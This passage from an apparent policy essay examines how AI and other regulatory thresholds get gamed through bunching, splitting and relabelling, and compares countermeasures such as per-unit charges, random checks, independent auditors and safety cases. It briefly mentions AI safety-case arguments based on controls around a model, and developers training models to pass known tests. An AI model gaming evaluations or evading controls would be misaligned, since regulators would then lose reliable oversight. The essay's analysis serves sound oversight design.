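A lower reporting threshold would bring more of the scattered AI failures to officials' attention, but developers could then stay just under the new line. Regulators can also change other parts of a trigger, such as how severe the consequences of crossing the line are, who knows where the line is, who takes the measurement, and what happens when the result is in doubt. Aggregation rules and purpose tests, the two defences against split cash deposits, are changes of this kind. Every design still allows some forms of gaming, and some designs create new problems.

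### Charging by the unit

In the model of bunching, a firm pays a lump sum of 50 once its size passes 100. If firms can hide units at a cost of 1 each, all those with ideal sizes from 100 to 150.5 report 100. If the regulator instead charges 0.9 for every unit above 100, a firm grows until its next unit would earn less than 0.9, so it stops 0.9 short of its ideal size. Only firms with ideal sizes from 100 to 100.9 then report 100. With ten firms per unit of ideal size, that is 9 firms instead of 505. No firm hides units, because hiding one costs 1 and saves 0.9.

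| Ideal size | With the lump sum of 50 | With 0.9 per unit above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | Runs at 105, reports 100, pays nothing | Runs at 105.1 and reports it, pays 4.59 |
| 130 | Runs at 129, reports 100, pays nothing | Runs at 129.1 and reports it, pays 26.19 |
| 200 | Runs at 200 and reports it, pays 50 | Runs at 199.1 and reports it, pays 89.19 |

The firms' real sizes barely differ between the two rules, but under the second the regulator receives true figures.

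A per-unit charge only works while it stays below the cost of hiding a unit. If hiding a unit cost 0.5, every firm with an ideal size above 100.5 would report exactly 100. A lump sum of 50 would do better, because firms with ideal sizes above about 200 would pay it rather than hide so many units. A regulator may therefore have to set the per-unit charge well below the harm. If each unit did damage worth 3, a charge of 0.9 would cover less than a third of it. Better measurement makes hiding more expensive and allows a higher charge.

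A charge that starts at 100 units also gives firms a reason to split. A firm that would otherwise produce 129.1 units and pay 26.19 can divide into two firms of 65 and pay nothing. If the charge started at the first unit, two firms of 65 would owe as much as one of 130. But then every tiny firm would have to measure its output and file a return, which thresholds are meant to prevent.

The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls, so improving a car by 0.1 miles per gallon can cut the tax by as much as $1,700 if the car is next to a step, and by nothing if it isn't. James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found in 2012 that car models bunched on the low-tax side of the steps. They estimated that the steps rewarded carmakers at a rate of about $4,720 for each extra mile per gallon, when the benefit to society was about $800. Carmakers therefore spent more on some of these small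 improvements than the improvements were worth, and had little reason to improve other cars.

Officials can't always scale their response to the harm. They either grant an export licence or refuse it, for example, but they can still choose where to draw the line. If they draw it just under the product they want to stop, the seller can offer a new one slightly below the line, as Nvidia did in China when it replaced its A100 chip with the A800. If they draw it just above the products they are content to leave alone, a product designed to fit under it will be hardly better than what buyers can already get. But this also restricts everything in between, including products that may do little harm.

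### Hidden and random checks

People can only steer around a check if they know when and where it will happen. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers to work out when an authority should announce its checks. As an invented example, suppose police can watch one mile in every ten and the fine for speeding is 100. If drivers don't know which mile police are watching, the expected fine for speeding is 10 a mile. A driver who values speeding at 8 a mile slows down everywhere, but one who values it at 12 speeds everywhere. If police announce which mile they are watching, both drivers slow down there and speed on the other nine.

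| What the police do | Speeding is worth 8 a mile | Speeding is worth 12 a mile |
|---|---|---|
| Hide on one mile in ten | Deters it on all ten miles | Deters it on none |
| Announce the mile | Deters it on one mile | Deters it on one mile |
| Hide, but only on announced days, four in every five | Deters it on all ten miles, four days in five | Deters it on all ten miles, four days in five |

The last row uses the same number of officers. If the police stay home every fifth day, they can watch an average of 1.25 miles in ten on the other four days, which raises the expected fine to 12.5. This is a simple police crackdown. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that random bursts of heavy enforcement can be part of the best policing strategy, and finds support for this in Belgian traffic data.

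Hiding the trigger works best when complying is so easy that a small chance of a penalty is reason enough to do it. When complying is hard, the authority has to concentrate its effort, raise the penalty or do both. Lazear similarly concludes that students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires, since they may otherwise give up on the whole subject.

A regulator could also hide the threshold. Suppose it drew the threshold at random each year from the range 70 to 130 and kept the lump sum of 50. Within that range, each extra unit would raise a firm's chance of paying by 1 in 60, adding about 0.83 to the expected charge. A firm that didn't mind risk would then lose money by hiding units at a cost of 1 each. Firms would learn a threshold that stayed the same from year to year, but if it changed, a firm of size 100 might pay 50 one year and nothing the next, which few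 courts would accept from a tax authority.

American air monitoring provides evidence of what polluters do when the monitoring schedule is public. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to decide whether each county meets national limits for particle pollution. The EPA estimated in the 1990s that running a site cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and about $21,000 if it ran one day in six. Many sites therefore ran every sixth day, and the EPA published the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite readings to compare monitored and unmonitored days at these sites. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was above 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had been good.

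The gap also disappeared after a monitor was retired, and Zou found none around sites that measured every day. Few other explanations would account for a gap that repeats every six days and disappears when monitoring stops. Local governments seem to have contributed, since cities were 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to pollute less.

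Zou found that the gap between monitored and unmonitored days came mostly from real cuts on monitored days rather than from moving pollution to other days. So the rule did reduce pollution, but the readings overstated the reduction. If pollution falls by 1.6 percent on one day in six, the yearly average falls by less than 0.3 percent, while the official figure falls by 1.6 percent.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) partly supports this. It estimates that from 2014 to 2020, particle pollution around sites that monitored every third day was about 9 percent higher on unmonitored days. Its result for sites that monitored every sixth day was inconclusive. Some sites had cleaner air on unmonitored days, and the inspectors found no sign of malicious behaviour at any particular site. But 18 percent of the sites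 with worse air on unmonitored days would have gone from meeting the limit to breaking it if their measurements had reflected the higher pollution on those days.

The inspectors recommended that the EPA share the schedule only with the agencies and laboratories that run the monitors, and the EPA agreed. This should make gaming harder for factories, though anyone who learns two monitoring dates can work out a cycle that repeats every third or sixth day. It doesn't stop gaming by local governments, which still receive the schedule and have their own reasons to want good readings. The inspectors also recommended regular comparison with satellite and similar data, and the EPA agreed to that too. This second measure looks stronger because local agencies don't control those measurements.

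Regulators can also penalize missing data. In an interview with the magazine Resources, Zou described the EPA's Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants. If a plant's data fall below a set standard of completeness, the EPA fills each gap with the highest reading from the recent past. A plant therefore gains nothing by switching off its monitor when emissions are high, and according to Zou, plants report very complete data.

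Uncertainty can also affect how people divide their effort between tasks. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks who alone knows which one is easier. If the employer publishes the pay formula, the worker concentrates on the easier task, even when offered a choice of formulas. The paper also considers an employer who commits in advance to picking one of two formulas at random once the work is done, with each formula favouring a different task.

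For example, suppose a hospital has 10 hours to divide between two kinds of care, and its reward is the square root of the hours it gives to whichever kind inspectors score. If it knows which kind they will score, it gives that kind all 10 hours and earns about 3.16. If they will toss a coin, its best choice is 5 hours each, which earns about 2.24 either way. The hospital then neglects neither kind of care, but it earns less, so whoever pays it would have to offer more to keep it. The result also depends on the hospital's attitude to risk. If the reward were proportional to the hours, any division would earn 5 on average, and the hospital might as well give all 10 hours to the easier kind of care.

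Ederer and colleagues prove that at least one published formula works better than this kind of uncertainty if the worker has no private knowledge or isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks. The uncertainty works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, so it may suit hospitals and schools better than AI companies, which often take large risks on purpose.

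### Standards, discretion and chance

Like a random trigger, a standard leaves people unsure where the line is, but an official or judge decides the case afterwards. Kaplow treats whether to settle what the law requires before or after people act, and how detailed to make it, as separate choices. The American chip rule of 2023, which used a measure of performance density, was more complicated than the rule it replaced, but it was still a rule, and engineers could calculate its limits just as precisely. A ban on exporting any chip "about as useful for training AI" as a restricted one would have been a standard, despite being much simpler.

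Whether a standard is affordable depends partly on the number of cases. Suppose a precise rule costs $5 million to research and write, and deciding each case under a standard costs $100,000 more than under the rule. The rule is then cheaper if there are more than 50 cases. Banks handle millions of cash transactions above $10,000 every year, so judging each one would be impractical. Only a few dozen companies train very large AI models, so officials could afford to examine each company.

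Standards reduce bunching because nobody can tell exactly where to stop, but companies can exploit them in other ways. What counts as a "reasonable" precaution depends partly on its cost, which a company knows better than the regulator does, so a plant that could clean up cheaply may claim that it can't. Officials may also treat similar firms differently, or favour the ones they know. Their decisions are also hard to predict, which is why the European Court of Justice rejected the Commission's power over small mergers. Discretion has no effect on companies that doubt officials will use it, and the 16 months between Raimondo's warning and the control on the H20 gave chip companies reason to doubt.

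Credibility is an even greater problem between states, because a defender that threatens war over a reef would be foolish to carry out the threat. Schelling called his solution "the threat that leaves something to chance." A state can credibly threaten to do something that makes war a little more likely, even if it would never choose war.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that taking a reef is worth 2 to a state and that each side would lose 1,000 in a war. At each attempt, the defender sends ships to crowd the other side's ships, with a 0.3 percent chance of a collision that leads to war. The attempt then carries an expected loss of 3, more than the reef is worth. Unlike a declared red line, this risk starts with the first attempt, so no amount of trespassing is safe. But the defender runs the same risk to protect a reef worth only 2, so the threat makes sense only if the defender expects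 the other side to back down, or to take much more if unopposed. If both sides persisted through ten attempts, there would be about a 3 percent chance of a war that neither had chosen.

### Several measures, early warnings and scheduled review

Adding a second measure can make gaming harder or easier, depending on how the rule combines the two. Suppose a company would have to spend $3 million to lower one measure and $8 million to lower the other. If the trigger requires both measures to be high, as the chip rule of 2022 did, the company can avoid it for $3 million. If either measure is enough, the company has to lower both, which costs $11 million. A weighted average of several measures is easier to game than it looks, because the company can work on whichever is cheapest to move. *U.S. News* ranked American law schools on several published measures with fixed weights, and Ederer and colleagues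 describe schools admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores and creating jobs for their own graduates. An either-or rule is harder to game but catches more harmless cases. If each of four independent measures wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless firms, a rule triggered by any one of them flags about 19 percent.

An early-warning margin is a lower threshold with a mild response, such as more frequent measurement. Its size should depend on how fast the measure can rise between checks. If a plant's emissions can grow by 9 tonnes a year and inspectors come every two years, a warning at 95 tonnes is too late for a limit of 100, since the plant could go from 94 to 112 between visits. Inspectors would need a warning at about 82 tonnes, or lower if the meter is inaccurate. The response has to be light, because a burdensome one would encourage bunching just below the warning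 level. A warning also doesn't guarantee action. For example, governments that protest each small seizure of territory may still do nothing when the seizures add up.

Scheduled review keeps a threshold from going out of date, as the $10,000 cash threshold has since the early 1970s. The EPA must review its national air-quality limits every five years, but regions may not meet a new limit promptly. In 2024 the EPA lowered its yearly limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, but California's latest plan for the San Joaquin Valley still dealt with the old limit and asked for until 2030 to meet it. AI thresholds need review far more often. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure as well as the number when technology changes. Each review also gives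 companies a chance to lobby for a looser rule.

### Designating models below the compute line

The EU's AI Act combines its compute threshold with discretion. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a large effect on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

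This power could close several gaps left by measuring only training compute. The Commission could designate a small model that had learned from a much larger one, or a model that one company trained with 8×10<sup>24</sup> operations and another trained further until it slightly exceeded the threshold. It could also consider an unusually efficient model such as DeepSeek's V3. The listed criteria make this power more predictable than the one the Commission claimed over small mergers, and, unlike that one, legislators granted it explicitly.

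A moderate chance of designation would reduce bunching but not end it. Suppose a firm in the earlier model had a 50% chance of paying the lump sum of 50 even if it stayed at 100. Staying there would then save it only 25 on average. Firms would stop there if their ideal size was up to about 107, instead of 110, so halving the saving would shorten the range by less than a third.

The Commission has to find these models before it can designate them, since developers don't have to notify it of a model trained with 9×10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations. Benchmark results and user numbers mostly become available after release, so designation will usually come too late for duties that should begin during training, such as protecting a model from theft.

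Some developers may try to avoid designation by staying outside the Act altogether. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could add a person to approve an AI system's output, then argue that the system lacks the autonomy that the Act's definition of an AI system requires. They compare this with seed producers who avoided EU rules on genetic modification by using radiation and chemicals to produce similar seeds. A court would probably not accept the argument about the human approver, since the definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". An official who can look at what the approver actually does is better placed to reject it than one who has to apply a checklist.

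### Rules aimed at companies

Lawmakers can also attach duties to the company instead of the model. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed triggers based on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. Once a company crossed the threshold, its duties would cover its models in general, including those it used only internally.

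Suppose a company trains a model with 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations, keeps it for its own use, and sells a smaller model that learned from it. A rule triggered by the release of a large model misses both models, while a rule that applies to the company covers them. The company can't escape the second rule by moving compute from one stage of training to another or by calling an update the same model. That rule also suits gradual change. A company that automates its research a little at a time may never release anything that marks a clear step, but a regulator with continuing access to the company could follow the change.

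The new threshold is open to gaming too. Chinese firms that wanted a tax cut relabelled administrative spending as research, and a trigger based on research spending would give AI companies a reason to relabel research as administrative spending. Even a rule that counts affiliates, as California's does, won't count independent firms that share models as one company. Company-based rules also miss small teams that use very efficient methods, which is the strongest reason to keep a separate trigger based on what a model can do.

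In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply only to developers above both the revenue and compute thresholds, so a developer can avoid them by staying under either one. A law would be harder to avoid if it covered any company above the revenue threshold that trained advanced models, as well as any company whose model did badly on independent safety tests. Such a law would also cover more companies that pose little danger.

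### Auditors the developer doesn't choose

Outside auditors help only if they have a reason to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, these auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

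The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. It also involved chimney readings, which a second engineer can check in an hour. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities takes longer and requires more judgement. But AI developers now mostly choose and pay their outside testers, as the Gujarat factories did. A fixed fee from a common fund would remove the same temptation to please the client.

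Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, because both can reveal facts that developers don't publish. An embedded evaluator would go further by working inside the company, much as American bank supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks. They could see models that the company never releases and learn of a training run before it ended. An embedded evaluator could also have asked OpenAI how it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, instead of reading about it in a report. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. Regular rotation would reduce this risk, though it would also remove people who know the systems well.

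Evaluators can also keep their tests secret and vary the timing, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. But by Lazear's arithmetic, even if an evaluator were certain to catch a violation of SB 53, the maximum fine of $1 million alone would not deter a company that expected to earn $50 million by releasing its model a month early. Unless fear for its reputation deters the company, better detection has to come with a larger penalty or the power to delay the release.

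Auditors help most against false figures, narrow readings and undisclosed training runs, and less against thresholds that a company has set too high for any model to reach.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made operators of offshore oil and gas installations write them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. An operator has to identify what could go wrong, explain how it controls each danger, and get the regulator to accept the case before operating.

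Several AI researchers have proposed that developers of advanced models show that their models are safe. A 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues sets out arguments a developer might use: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, or it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could. Under a capability threshold, by contrast, a developer usually adds safeguards only after evidence shows that a model is dangerous.

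This difference matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose 100 models are tested, 30 get unclear results, and 5 of those 30 are dangerous. If developers may release a model unless tests show danger, all 30 go out, including the 5 dangerous ones, whereas if they must first show that a model is safe, all 30 wait, including the 25 harmless ones. A developer that may release whenever the result is unclear also has little reason to improve the tests, while one that has to wait will want tests that can clear its harmless models. The Acid Rain Program gives power plants a similar reason to keep their monitors running.

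Despite uncertainty, OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, though it did not make the same assumption about the model's cyber ability. A safety case would have required OpenAI to argue that the model lacked this autonomy before using it widely inside the company.

Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was full of errors and had missed the fatal danger. The people who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company with a launch date has at least as strong a reason to start from the conclusion it wants, so a regulator needs staff who can find the weak step in its argument.

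Lawmakers must still decide who has to write a safety case, which brings back the problem of setting a threshold. Extending the duty to every small model would be unreasonable, and restricting it to models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would give developers a strong reason to stay at 9×10<sup>25</sup>. A designation power or a company-based rule fits better, because the duty is too heavy to depend on a single number that developers can adjust.

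### How the designs compare

The entries on charges, hidden checks and auditors draw on evidence from other fields. The entries on company-based rules and safety cases rest mostly on reasoning, because nobody has yet tested either design on AI developers who were trying to avoid it.

| Design | Bunching | Splitting | Relabelling | Salami tactics | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per unit | Nearly ends it if hiding costs more than the charge | Stops it only if the charge starts at the first unit | Little effect | Works if small responses are cheap | The charge may have to stay far below the harm |
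| Hidden or random checks | Work against gaming of the schedule; a secret threshold spreads out the pile | Little effect | Help if the checker also varies what it measures | A small risk of war can deter each step | Unequal treatment, or accidental war |
| Discretion and designation | Reduce it | Strong, if officials learn of the parts | Strong | Strong only if rivals or companies expect action | Hard to predict, and slow |
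| Several measures, any one of which is enough | Makes it more expensive | Little effect | Makes it more expensive | Little effect | Catches more harmless cases |
| Early-warning margin | Moves it lower if the first response is heavy | Little effect | Little effect | Gives time to act | More reports to read |
| Scheduled review | Moves it to a new line | Can close known gaps | Can add new categories | Limits how long it goes unanswered | Lobbying and delay |
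| Aggregation rule | No effect | Strong within the period or group it covers | No effect | Reveals the total, but rival states must still respond | Catches people who planned nothing |
| Purpose test | Catches deliberate cases | Strong if officials can prove intent | Strong if officials can prove intent | Weak, because rivals hide their plans | Needs evidence of motive |
| Company-based rule | Moves it to the company's own figures | Strong within one company and its affiliates | Strong for changes of model name or training stage | Suits gradual progress inside a company | Misses small, efficient developers |
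| Independent auditors | Expose false figures but not lawful adjustments | Can find undisclosed links | Can challenge narrow readings | Can follow changes over time | Expense, and loss of independence |
| Safety case | Remains at the line that decides who must write one | Strong if the case must cover the whole system | Strong, because the developer must justify the category | Strong if each case covers earlier changes too | Delays harmless models, and can become a paper exercise |
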